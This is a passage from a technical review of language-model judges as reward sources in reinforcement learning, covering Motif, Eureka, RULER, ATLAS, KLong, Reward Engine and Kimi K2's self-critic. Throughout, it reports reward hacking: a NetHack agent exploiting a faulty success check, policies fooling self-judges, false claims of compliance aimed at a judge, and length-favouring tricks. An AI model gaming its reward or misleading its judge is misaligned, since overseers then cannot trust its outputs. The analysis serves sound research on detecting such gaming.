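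This behavior emerged only when the two rewards were combined. The task's reward is zero until the last step, and an agent trained only on it learned nothing because it never got there. An agent trained only on Llama 2's preferences learned to survive and fight, but had no reason to stand peacefully beside a monster. The agent trained on both could stay alive and kill the mold, so it could presumably meet the success condition by accident, and the task's reward then reinforced whatever had led up to it. The published settings multiply the Oracle's 50 points by 10 and Llama 2's reward by 0.1, so one success earns as much reward as 5,000 new messages rated one standard deviation above average.

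The researchers call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that lead to acceptable behavior separately lead to unwanted behavior when combined. The name slightly understates the problem with the task's reward, whose check was faulty from the start. The agent trained on that reward alone behaved acceptably only because it was not skilled enough to exploit the fault. Llama 2's judgments made the agent trained on both rewards capable enough to exploit this mistake in a hand-written program, but the agent was not exploiting an error in the judgments themselves.

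With the reworded prompt, the agent descended through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. D'Oro suggests that engineers may hardly be able to predict how a prompt's wording will affect the agent's behavior. Fixing the success check is more dependable. When the researchers counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating, the agent trained on the combined rewards still sometimes succeeded, though less often.

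### Should the language model play or judge?

A language model that can judge NetHack might also be able to play it. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) compared judging with playing on difficult web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose actions directly, with worked examples in its prompt and several chances to criticise its own plans. Two open models, Llama 3 and the much smaller PaliGemma, supplied preferences that were used to train reward models for ordinary reinforcement learning agents.

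GPT-4o matched those agents on the web tasks and did worse on the other three. One likely reason is that language models were poor at predicting the effects of their actions. When asked to predict the next observation, they were right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. Judging whether an event is good doesn't require predicting what happens next.

The main comparison gives the judges an advantage, because the agents trained on their preferences practised and GPT-4o did not. A further experiment therefore trained language models to act. After a million steps of data, a model that imitated expert examples succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 72% for an agent trained on preferences, but the imitating model used roughly 350 times as much computation. A model trained by reinforcement learning without expert examples reached 9%.

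These results come from 2024 models. Frontier models have since become much better at acting, and systems such as ART·E train one language model to act while another judges it. The comparison between kinds of reward may stay valid for longer. Besides preferences, the researchers tried scores from 0 to 5, reward functions written as code, and a measure of how closely an observation resembled a description of the goal. Only preferences worked in all four settings. Scores from 0 to 5 did nearly as well on the web tasks but much worse in NetHack.

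Klissarov and colleagues also tried to replace Motif's hand-written repetition count with an instruction to the language model to prefer sequences without repetition. This worked about as well as the count, but only when the language model judged fresh play from the current agent and the reward model received several observations at once. With preferences from a fixed dataset, performance collapsed, probably because the agent soon behaved unlike anything in the data.

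### Reward functions written as code

A language model can also write the reward function itself, as a short program. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4, the frontier model of the time, a description of a robot task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define its variables. One of the resulting programs, for a robot hand turning an object to a target position, ends with

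$$\text{reward} = 0.5 \times \text{rotation} + 0.3 \times \text{closeness} - 0.2 \times \text{spin penalty}$$

where the rotation term grows as the object nears its target, the closeness term depends on the distance from the fingertips to the object, and the penalty applies when the object spins too fast.

Eureka finds such programs by search. GPT-4 writes 16 candidates, and the system trains a policy on each and keeps the candidate whose policy scores best on a measure of success supplied with the task. The system then shows GPT-4 how each term of the winning program changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 revisions. Five independent runs of five rounds each produce 400 candidates per task. The final programs beat reward functions written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. This is a strong result, though the experts' functions had not gone through the same search.

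*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relied on human comments instead of an automatic search. A user watches a video of the trained robot and says what is wrong, and GPT-4 rewrites the reward code. For example, the user might say that a four-legged robot told to lie down has done so upside down. Even without comments, the generated code performed about as well as expert code, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

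| | Preferences in a small network (Motif) | Reward code (Eureka, Text2Reward) |
|---|---|---|
| What people can inspect | Llama 2's written reasons and the reward for any message | Every term and weight |
| Cost at each step | One pass through a small network | A few lines of arithmetic |
| Main cost beforehand | 500,000 comparisons | In Eureka, up to 400 training runs |
| What it can reward | Events that the messages describe | Quantities that the program's variables measure |

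Readable reward code is an advantage, but reading it doesn't reveal what an agent will do to maximise the reward. Randløv and Alstrøm's reward was also easy to read, and it led their bicycle agent to ride in circles.

Reward code works best when the simulator supplies exact positions and angles, and is much less useful when the important facts are in a picture or a paragraph. In the 2025 comparison, reward code that GPT-4o wrote for the robot arm from camera images gave 0% success without an expert demonstration and 79% with one. When GPT-4o was given numerical measurements instead, its code reached 5%, or 76% if the prompt also explained useful background functions. A reward based on PaliGemma's preferences reached 72% from images alone.

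Eureka also relies on people to define the measure of success that guides its search, and that measure can miss what they want. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with human comments for a running robot, most of the 20 people they asked preferred the new gait, even though it was slightly slower. Cardenoso and Caarls tried to remove this dependence with LEARN-Opt, in which language models derive measures of success from a description of the task. It performed about as well as Eureka or better, but the average candidate reward function failed, so it took several runs to find a good one.

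*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2025) uses the two approaches together. It uses a language model's preferences to create a reward for each of several skills, and code written by a language model to help train and combine those skills.

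## Tool-using agents: ranking attempts and grading them by rubric

Motif's language model compared two short messages at a time. An agent that searches an inbox or answers customers produces trajectories thousands of words long, and the judge has to interpret each one in full. RULER and ATLAS do this without a reward function written for each task. RULER shows the judge several attempts at one task and has it score them side by side. In ATLAS, a frontier model writes a rubric for each task, and a smaller model grades every attempt against it.

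### Scoring attempts side by side

OpenPipe's *RULER*, short for Relative Universal LLM-Elicited Rewards, has been part of the ART library since July 2025. It works in four steps:

1. The policy makes several attempts at one task. OpenPipe recommends four to eight, because a very large group can confuse the judge.
2. RULER strips out the opening text that the attempts share, so that the judge reads it only once.
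3. The judge reads all the attempts in one prompt and gives each a short explanation and a score from 0 to 1.
4. GRPO uses the scores as rewards.

The judge infers the goal from the agent's system prompt, the instructions at the start of every attempt. In OpenPipe's toy example, the task is to tell a funny joke about computers. A joke about computers crashing at parties gets 0.9, a weak pun gets 0.5, and a remark about why the sky is blue gets 0.1.

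Comparing attempts is easier than scoring each in isolation, largely because the judge doesn't need a stable standard. If its strictness drifts by 0.1 between separate calls, equally good attempts can get scores that differ by 0.1. When the judge scores the whole group in one call, it is roughly as strict with every attempt, and GRPO cancels out the shared strictness. The other attempts also show the judge what was possible. For example, giving up after two searches looks reasonable until the judge sees that another attempt found the email on the third.

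### What GRPO keeps and what it throws away

GRPO discards the average level of the scores and their overall spread, but it keeps their relative spacing. OpenPipe's documentation is therefore nearly, but not exactly, right to describe GRPO as needing only the relative rankings.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1, 0, −1 |
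| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.69, 0.46, −1.15 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 1.15, −0.46, −0.69 |

The last two rows rank the attempts in the same order, but training reinforces the middle attempt in one and discourages it in the other.

The first two rows are more worrying, because training pushes the policy equally hard in both. The first group contains a success, a middling attempt and a failure, while the second contains three failures that the judge scored almost the same. Rewarding the best of three failures can help early in training, when it may be closer to a success and so earn partial credit that no engineer had to define. But a gap of 0.02 could easily be noise, or arise because one attempt apologized more politely for failing.

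The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The first group's advantages are then 0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the second group's are 0.02, 0 and −0.02, so the group with a success counts twenty times as much. Adding a larger constant to the standard deviation before dividing has a milder effect. With a constant of 0.1, the best attempt has an advantage of 0.8 in the first group and 0.17 in the second.

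Both remedies work only if the judge gives bad groups low scores. If all three attempts in a group fail and the judge is told to compare them, it may well give the best one 0.9, and the scores then won't show that the whole group failed.

OpenPipe lets engineers add a separately computed reward, which helps in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to a wrong answer, 0.5 to the right one and 0.1 to another wrong one. Adding a bonus of 1 for the right answer changes their advantages, in the same order, from 1, 0 and −1 to 0.09, 0.95 and −1.04. If every attempt in a group fails, the bonus is zero for all of them and the advantages stay the same. An engineer would have to use the separate check to drop those groups or shrink their advantages, which would give up some partial credit.

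Fixed examples could also anchor the reward scale. *RankBuffer* (2026), a ranking method for written answers, starts with four stored answers of different quality for each question. If an attempt's reward were its rank among such examples, all attempts that ranked below the worst example would get the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from the differences between them.

Pass/fail verdicts have the opposite weakness, because they produce too many ties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true/false verdicts on each rubric criterion with ratings from 0 to 10, using each to train small models with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings and led to better test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B, the more capable of the two judges, ratings led to better scores in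 seven of eight comparisons, even though they agreed with the majority view of three stronger models less often than its verdicts did. The extra detail apparently helped more than the lower accuracy hurt. The gains were small. The largest with that judge was from 0.557 to 0.589, and the others were below 0.02.

### How well RULER worked

In his launch post, *Show HN* (2025), Corbitt reported that small Qwen2.5 models trained with RULER beat the best prompted frontier model on all four production tasks tested and beat models trained with hand-written rewards on three. In its documentation, OpenPipe calls the lead on those three tasks slight.

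This is the developer's own comparison. A slight lead means little without repeated runs, because results varied widely between runs in Zhu and colleagues' travel-planning experiments. The claim about frontier models also depends on how well the team prompted them. One reader asked why o3 had done so badly on the customer-support task, and nobody in the thread answered. Even if RULER only matches a hand-written reward, it is still useful because it saves the work of writing one.

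Another reader asked whether the order of the attempts affected the scores. Corbitt replied that RULER did nothing to correct for order, and that averaging the scores by position over many runs would reveal any bias. Shuffling the attempts would keep a bias from consistently favouring the same attempt, but the bias would still add noise to each group's scores. *RRC* (2026), which builds rewards from rankings of written answers, includes a variant that takes a majority of eight votes. Eight readings of long agent trajectories would be expensive.

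*GOPO* (2026) tests the more general idea that relative scores are enough, though on written answers. It trains on ranked rewards from a separate reward model. In two experiments, it matched the final validation reward of a GRPO run before its own training ended. GPT-5 preferred its answers from that point to those of the finished GRPO run 53% of the time in one experiment and 50% in the other. Using ranks therefore did no visible harm in these experiments, but a reward model that scores single answers is quite different from a judge that is given eight long trajectories in one prompt.

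### ATLAS: a rubric for every task

RULER handles a judge's shifting standard by putting the attempts in one prompt. Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, wrote the standard down instead. Their Microsoft Research system, ATLAS, trains small models to use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside services. The 28 services used in training offer 257 tools, from maps to medical calculators. Requests have several parts, and many routes can lead to a good answer.

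GPT-5 writes a rubric once for each of the 304 training tasks. Each rubric has 12 criteria in four categories, each with a weight from 1 to 10.

| Category | Criteria | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| Task fulfilment | 5 | Whether the agent did each part of the task |
| Tool appropriateness | 3 | Whether it chose suitable tools |
| Tool grounding | 2 | Whether its claims match what the tools returned |
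| Parameter accuracy | 2 | Whether it gave the tools the right inputs |

During training, Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, reads each trajectory and gives every criterion a score between 0 and 1. The score *S* for a category *c* is the weighted average of its criteria, and the reward *R* combines the four categories:

$$R = \sum_c \alpha_c S_c$$

Here α is a fixed weight for the category, highest for task fulfilment.

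In one published example, a user wants to know which game currently dominates the charts on Steam, an online games shop, and which five threads are hottest in that game's Reddit forum, with their titles and comment counts. GPT-5's criteria for task fulfilment were:

- identifying the right game (weight 10)
- using fresh data and reporting when the agent retrieved it, with the time zone (10)
- finding the right forum for the chosen game (9)
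- retrieving exactly five hot threads (9)
- giving exact titles and comment counts, with links (8)

If the judge marks each criterion as either fully met or not met, an agent that picks the wrong game but does everything else properly for that game scores 36 out of 46, or 0.78. An agent whose answer is perfect except that it leaves out the retrieval time gets the same score, even though the user asked for current figures and never mentioned a retrieval time. GPT-5's rubric relies on a poor guess about what matters, and an engineer writing a shaping bonus has to make the same kind of guess.

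The judge's instructions also don't quite fit every criterion. They define each score as the share of the trajectory's steps that the agent carried out correctly according to the criterion. That makes sense for tool inputs, but whether the agent named the right game is a yes-or-no question.

### Did the rubric let a small judge replace a large one?

Gupta and colleagues compared the rubric with generic instructions, which give the judge no task-specific criteria for scoring a trajectory. They tried each with two judges, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024. OpenAI's o4-mini served as the reference judge, used only to measure results and not to give training rewards. The table shows its task-fulfilment scores, from 0 to 10, for policies with 7 and 4 billion parameters. "Familiar" means 104 new tasks with services from training, and "mixed" means 100 tasks that also draw on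 11 new services.

| Training reward | 7B, familiar | 7B, mixed | 4B, familiar | 4B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.33 | 2.82 | 2.73 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o, generic | 3.02 | 2.94 | 3.25 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-30B, generic | 2.84 | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.09 |
| GPT-4o, rubric | 3.13 | 3.52 | 3.43 | 3.91 |
| Qwen3-30B, rubric | 3.18 | 3.46 | 3.87 | 4.12 |

For either judge, the rubric beat generic instructions in every column, by between 0.11 and 1.03 points. This is the most convincing result in the table, even though each setting has only one figure and no confidence interval. (The paper's appendix gives 3.26 instead of 3.12 for one of the generic results, which still leaves the rubric well ahead.)

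The claim that the small judge beats the large one is weaker. When both used rubrics, they were nearly equal for the 7B policy, and Qwen3-30B was ahead by 0.44 and 0.21 for the 4B policy. The paper's introduction stresses the comparison between Qwen3-30B with a rubric and GPT-4o with generic instructions, which changes both the judge and the instructions. GPT-4o was also well behind the frontier by 2026. The experiment shows that a good rubric lets a modest open model judge as well as an older large one, but not how a current frontier judge would compare.

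With Qwen3-30B as the training judge, switching from generic instructions to the rubric raised task fulfilment but lowered the reference judge's grounding scores in all four columns. On familiar services, the 4B policy scored 4.49 for grounding before any training, 5.62 after training with generic instructions, and 4.01 after training with the rubric. With the rubric, it learned to complete more of each task but made more claims that the tools' output did not support.

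The drop in grounding seems more likely to have happened because the small judge missed unsupported claims than because the rubric has only two grounding criteria. When GPT-4o applied the same kind of rubric, grounding rose slightly in three of the four columns. Each setting was run only once, though, so this isn't conclusive.

### What judging costs

Gupta and colleagues argue that judging long trajectories with frontier models often dominates the cost of training. They don't report the saving in dollars, but it comes from having a cheap model do almost all the reading. Each of the 304 tasks gets four attempts per pass through the data, and a trained agent's trajectory averages about 11,000 tokens, so the cheap judge reads about 13.5 million tokens in every pass. GPT-5 writes 304 rubrics in total, however long training lasts.

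Token use also depends on how many criteria the engineer puts in each call. ATLAS gets all 12 of its scores from one call. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) also stores one rubric per prompt, but makes a separate yes/no call for each criterion. With ATLAS's 12 criteria, separate calls would use about 160 million tokens per pass, unless the system could reuse the computation from reading the trajectory.

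RULER's judge has to read just as many trajectories, so RULER's cost also depends mostly on the judge's price. OpenPipe's examples use o3, but its documentation says that cheaper models such as Qwen3 32B often work well. Scale AI's *rubrics as rewards* reports that giving a smaller judge a rubric makes it nearly as accurate as much larger ones.

A small judge probably needs criteria that leave little to interpretation. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) breaks each task into factual assertions that the judge can check against the state of the environment, and the agent's reward is the fraction that are true. ATLAS's rubric for the Steam task requires a "sensible" chart and a brief justification, which leaves much more to the judge's interpretation.

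### KLong: judging parts of a very long attempt

Some attempts are too long to train on in one piece. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine-learning research. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments. An attempt can take more than 12 hours and produces more text than the model can take in at once.

The team stopped attempts at a time limit and raised the limit in stages. They then split each attempt into overlapping sub-trajectories, every one beginning with the task and the paper. A judge scored the code for each sub-trajectory against a tree of criteria, which another AI agent had built from the paper and its official code. For sub-trajectory *i* of attempt *j*, the advantage is

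$$\hat{A}_{i,j} = Q_{i,j} - \operatorname{mean}(Q)$$

where *Q* is the judge's score and the mean covers all sub-trajectories of all attempts at the task. KLong doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a group of nearly equal scores has little influence.

Pooling the sub-trajectories may introduce a different distortion. The notation suggests that the judge scores the code as it stands at the end of each sub-trajectory. If so, early ones will tend to score low because the agent has not written much yet. Suppose one attempt scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on its successive sub-trajectories, and a better one scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The pooled mean is 0.35, so the better attempt's first sub-trajectory gets −0.15, even though it scored higher than the other attempt's first. Comparing only sub-trajectories from the same stage would give it +0.05.

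On PaperBench, a set of 20 papers to reproduce, imitating long trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised KLong's average score from 38.63 to 55.92, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.59. Most of the gain came from imitation, and the 6.67 points from reinforcement learning reflect the whole procedure, including the longer time limits. Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about ten times as many parameters, scored 51.31, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 69.75.

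PaperBench's official judge is o3-mini, but Liu and colleagues used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge during training, partly to save money and partly to avoid training the agent directly against the benchmark's own grader. Most attempts hit the time limit together, so the judge received many requests at once, and the machines running the agents sat idle while it worked through them. The team used this idle time to start the next round of attempts.

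### The hand work that remains

OpenPipe advertises RULER as needing no labelled data, expert feedback or hand-written reward functions. It estimates that RULER makes implementation two to three times faster, which would still leave a third to a half of the work.

If every attempt gets a low score, OpenPipe advises first checking whether the system prompt clearly defines the task. Engineers can also replace the default rubric, for instance to reward concise answers or penalise emojis.

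Corbitt described the rest in a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*. His team first writes down what the customer considers good and bad. A judge scores a batch of outputs, the customer looks at some of the highest and lowest scores, and the team revises the judge's prompt until the scores look reasonable. They then train for 30 or 40 steps and check again. At this point they often find that the judge favors long answers and the policy has begun to write them. The team usually does three to eight of these short runs before letting training continue for hundreds or thousands of steps.

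When the policy learns a trick, Corbitt usually adds another judge that penalises it. He finds reward hacking easy to spot because the policy then uses the trick at every opportunity. This is plausible for obvious tricks, such as using one headline for every article, but less so for a problem like ATLAS's drop in grounding, where a customer would have to compare each claim with the tools' output. The method also relies on runs being cheap enough to repeat. Corbitt's runs cost between a few dozen and a few hundred dollars, and he acknowledged that a frontier developer can't casually repeat one that costs hundreds of millions.

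ATLAS automates more, but people still chose the four categories, the number of criteria in each, the guidance on weights, and how much each category counts toward the reward. The published prompt for GPT-5 also includes a sample solution and an instruction not to base the rubric on that solution alone. The team kept only training tasks that a trillion-parameter version of Kimi K2 could at least partly complete.

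Engineers also have to decide whether the judge explains its verdict and, if so, whether the explanation comes first. RULER's judge writes its explanation before its score. Zhang and colleagues tried both orders, as well as verdicts without explanations. Putting the verdict before the explanation gave the best policy, or tied for best, in all eight comparisons with a weak 3-billion-parameter judge, but in only four of eight with GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that when a weak judge explains first, a faulty explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. They also found that more accurate judgments did not always lead to better policies, so an engineer can't choose a judge by its accuracy alone.

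Using a model as the judge does reduce manual work. ATLAS used one set of instructions for all 304 of its tasks, and writing 304 reward functions would have taken more work. Most of the remaining work is writing in plain language and checking, which people can do without knowing how to program a reward. They still have to notice when the judge's scores don't match what they meant.

### Testing a reward before using it

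In *Reward Engine*, Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to automate some of that checking. Their running example is a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. A program that only checks whether the file exists would pass the report, and a judge relying on a general impression of its quality might too.

Reward Engine, developed at Huawei, builds a separate reward for each task:

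1. Three language-model reviewers list what a good result requires before they see any output, then revise their lists after looking at a few initial attempts. Another model call merges the lists.
2. The system ties each requirement to a repeatable check. This can be code that recalculates the completion rate, or a model's judgment of specific evidence. Each check returns a verdict along with the evidence for it.
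3. The system creates test cases for the checks. Some should pass, some contain a deliberate error and some are near misses. Other language-model judges label them without seeing the reward.
4. When a check disagrees with a label, the system tries to repair the reward. It accepts a repair only if the repair fixes at least one disagreement, loses no case on which the reward already agreed with the label, and leaves no case undecided.
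5. The system freezes the reward before the agent uses it.

The researchers tested this on 50 office tasks and 104 tasks from Claw-Eval, a benchmark for agents. The reward did not reverse the benchmark grader's order for 82.3% of output pairs on the office tasks and 80.5% on Claw-Eval. Using the reward to revise outputs and choose between them raised the share of office tasks passed in all three runs from 45.0% to 54.0%, and the share of Claw-Eval tasks from 78.4% to 83.7%. The average score rose by about 2 points on Claw-Eval and by 1.2 points on the office tasks, though the office-task rise could have been chance.

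Feng and colleagues did not use the reward to train a policy, which would be a much harder test. An agent that revises a report once or twice has little chance to find faults the checks miss, whereas GRPO reinforces any fault that scores well across thousands of attempts. The researchers acknowledge that an agent can still exploit a frozen reward. Even before any exploitation, the reward misordered nearly one pair in five.

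The quality of the counterexamples is also limited by the models that produce and label them. Feng and colleagues did not measure how accurate the labels are, and the rule for accepting repairs preserves agreement with a label whether or not it is correct. If all three reviewers miss a requirement, the reward does not check for it, and the tests are unlikely to expose the gap.

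## Kimi K2: a model that judges its own answers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes how the model ranked its own answers to open-ended requests during training, and how Moonshot kept training it to judge those answers as they changed. Reward Engine, by contrast, freezes its reward before the agent uses it. Moonshot has since released larger models, including the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K3* (2026).

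### Filtering simulated attempts

Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot taught K2 to use tools by having it imitate successful trajectories. Real services are expensive to set up on a large scale, so Moonshot simulated many of them:

1. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones.
2. It created thousands of agents by combining system prompts with sets of tools, and wrote tasks for them. Each task had a rubric with success criteria, expected patterns of tool use and checkpoints.
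3. Language models played the users, while a simulator returned tool results, kept track of changes and sometimes produced partial failures.
4. A judge compared each trajectory with the task's rubric, and Moonshot kept only those that met the success criteria.

A judge's mistakes do limited damage here. If it rejects a good trajectory, Moonshot loses one example out of tens of thousands. If it accepts a bad one, K2 imitates the error, but this training doesn't steer K2 toward other errors the judge would accept, as reinforcement learning can. For coding, Moonshot also used real sandboxes, where test results don't depend on how realistic the simulator is.

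### Programs, tests and false claims of compliance

During reinforcement learning, programs checked K2's answers to maths, science and logic problems, and unit tests checked its code. Moonshot dropped problems that the model from the imitation stage almost always or almost never solved, because K2 would learn little from them. Many of the software tasks came from bug reports and code changes on GitHub.

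Moonshot also classes instruction-following as a verifiable task, but programs can check only part of it. Code checks requirements such as length, and a language model judges those that need interpretation. A model in training could mislead a careless judge by claiming to have met a requirement that it hasn't. For example, when asked for a summary that a ten-year-old could follow, it might write a dense paragraph and add that any ten-year-old could follow it. Moonshot therefore added a "hack-check" that looks specifically for such false claims. Moonshot doesn't explain how the check works or how often it catches them.

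Moonshot also trained a separate judge to find sentences that make factual claims without support in the context. A similar judge might have helped in ATLAS, where the agent made more unsupported claims after training with a rubric. K2 scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document. That was the highest score among the models Moonshot compared, but it is unclear how much the judge contributed.

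### How K2 ranks its own answers

For creative writing, advice and other open-ended requests, K2 writes answers as the actor and judges them as the critic.

1. During supervised training, K2 learns to compare answers from public and in-house collections of preferences.
2. The actor writes several answers to a request.
3. The critic compares the answers in pairs, using a set of rubrics, and ranks them.
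4. Training makes the higher-ranked answers more likely.
5. K2 also attempts tasks with checkable answers, and Moonshot uses the results to keep training the critic.

The critic works from three kinds of rubric.

| Rubric | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Qualities that Moonshot wants in general | Avoid needless detail and long lists; keep the conversation natural; don't flatter the user or comment on how odd the question is |
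| Prescriptive | Preventing reward hacking | Don't open with praise such as "Good question!"; don't explain why the answer is good |
| Human-written | Particular kinds of request | Not published |

The ban on explaining why an answer is good serves much the same purpose as the hack-check, since such explanations are useful mainly for persuading a judge. Some criteria are mandatory, but K2 can weigh the others against what Moonshot calls its "internal priors", so the model's existing preferences partly determine the ranking.

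Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favor confident answers. The rubrics reward a single clear recommendation and penalize phrases such as "I might be wrong", so K2 may overstate its certainty when a question has no clear answer. Neither of the two published prescriptive rules covers hedging, so the critic presumably used a longer list.

To update the policy, Moonshot minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^2$$

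where *K* is the number of answers, *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *y*ᵢ, *r̄* is the group's mean reward, and π and π_old are the new and old policies. The constant τ limits how far the policy moves. An answer's term is zero when its probability has changed by a factor of

$$e^{(r_i-\bar r)/\tau}$$

With τ = 1, an answer that scores 0.5 above average should become about 1.65 times as likely, and one that scores 0.5 below should become about 0.61 times as likely.

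Unlike GRPO, this formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify tiny differences in reward. But ranking the answers can turn tiny differences in quality into large differences in reward before the formula is applied. Moonshot doesn't say how it converts rankings into rewards. If each answer's reward were the share of comparisons it won, and the critic declared no ties, four answers would get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 even if they were almost equally good.

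### Does skill at judging maths carry over?

Moonshot argues that training the critic on checkable tasks also improves its judgment of tasks that no program can check. The argument needs several premises:

1. Programs can establish which answers to checkable tasks are right, so training can improve the critic's verdicts on them.
2. Part of what the critic learns this way is general, such as noticing a contradiction or an ignored instruction.
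3. These general skills help to distinguish better open-ended answers from worse ones.
4. The critic uses the skills on open-ended answers, even though no program corrects its verdicts there.
5. Training on K2's latest attempts keeps the critic competent as the policy changes.

Programs can clearly train a critic on maths, and the critic plausibly learns some general skills too, because the same network judges everything. But it's doubtful how much those skills matter for open-ended work. Two condolence letters may both be coherent and follow every instruction, yet one is moving and the other is stiff. To choose between them, the critic has to rely on its rubrics and preferences, and training on more maths problems won't reveal whether those preferences are wrong.

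The continual updates have a similar gap. If K2 learns a trick that works only in essays, its latest maths attempts won't contain that trick, so training the critic on those attempts can't teach it to reject the trick.

Some outside evidence indicates that K2 judges well on tasks that programs can't check. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, tested models as graders on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria tailored to each. K2's agreement with physicians was 0.693 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to GPT-4.1's 0.709. This suggests that the finished model grades well when it has detailed criteria, but it doesn't show that training on checkable tasks is the reason.

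### What Moonshot measured

K2's results are at least consistent with useful self-judging. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, an automated test in which an AI judge compares answers, K2 won 85.0% of the time, compared with 68.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 59.3% for DeepSeek-V3. On the hard prompts, K2 won 54.5%, behind Claude Opus 4 at 59.7%. An AI judge may favor the same kinds of answers as K2's critic, so human votes are better evidence. In July 2025, based on more than 3,000 votes, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

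None of this shows how much self-judging contributed, because the models differ in size, data and almost everything else. Moonshot ran controlled comparisons for its optimizer and its rephrased training data, but reports none for the critic. A fair test would be to train two copies of K2 from the same starting point, one with its own rankings and one with an outside judge's, and ask people to compare their answers.

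### A judge with the same blind spots

One objection to self-judging is that a model can't correct errors it can't detect. Suppose K2 writes eight answers, seven of which repeat a common misconception, and the critic makes the same mistake. The one correct answer loses all seven of its comparisons. If the reward is the share of comparisons won, that answer gets 0, the others average 0.57, and the group's mean is 0.5. With τ = 1, the training objective is then to make the correct answer about 40% less likely.

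The usual reply is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, tested this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 7 × 3 − 2 works. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO, using an untrained copy of the same model as the judge. The judge saw only the final answer, so the model being trained could not sway it with explanations.

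Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge and found that the wording was decisive. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers with every prompt. The policy later found ways to fool it under three of them, and true performance suffered. With the most explicit prompt, the judge remained reliable and the policy gained about 20%, roughly as much as when a program checked its answers.

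On simple integrals, the same kind of judge had false-positive and false-negative rates of around 10%, and the policy still improved, though the false-positive rate rose gradually during training. On problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition, the self-judged model plateaued at 43%, which Simonds and colleagues describe as an 8% improvement. They suspect that the frozen judge limited the model and suggest updating the judge and policy together, as K2 does.

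GPT-4o also judged a different Qwen model's answers to these integrals. Training raised that model's score from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42%. GPT-4o was also less sensitive to the wording of its instructions. An outside judge may help even when it is worse at the task, but this result can't be compared directly with self-judging because the starting models were different.

Ye and colleagues tested a setting closer to K2's, in which the judge updates during training and the answers are open-ended. Qwen3-32B trained on 4,000 of the easier HealthBench conversations and graded its own answers against HealthBench's criteria. GPT-4.1 then scored the trained models on 1,000 hard conversations.

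| Grader during training | Score on hard conversations |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.147 |
| Frozen copy of Qwen3-32B | 0.446 |
| The policy itself | 0.486 |
| The policy itself, with more random sampling when grading | 0.500 |

GPT-5 scored 0.462. The policy also became a slightly better grader, though it wasn't directly rewarded for grading well. The researchers suggest that better answers and better grading reinforced each other. The gain from updating the judge was much smaller than the gain from training itself, and the table gives one score per setting.

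The untrained model graded its own answers leniently, giving them an average of 0.288 on the hard conversations, compared with 0.147 from GPT-4.1. K2 gave those same answers 0.250, so most of the leniency probably came from weaker grading rather than favoritism. GRPO cancels out uniform leniency anyway.

This experiment addresses only part of the objection. Physicians had annotated HealthBench, so the model mostly had to recognise whether an answer met criteria it was given. Both the frozen and the updating judge also began as Qwen3-32B, so neither gave an independent assessment. The trained model's answers became longer and less clear, which the total score didn't reflect.

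Ye and colleagues also tried something like K2's critic training. They added 1,000 examples of GPT-4.1's grading to the training data and rewarded the policy for matching them. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.354 to 0.380 but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's. They suspect that the larger model already graded well enough and that the extra goal interfered with the rest of its training. So more training as a judge won't necessarily improve the answers of a model as large as K2.

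A more certain benefit of self-grading is that it saves money. In this experiment, it needed half as many GPUs because no separate judge had to run, and each training step took 25% to 35% less time.

### Kimi K2.5 brings judges to agents

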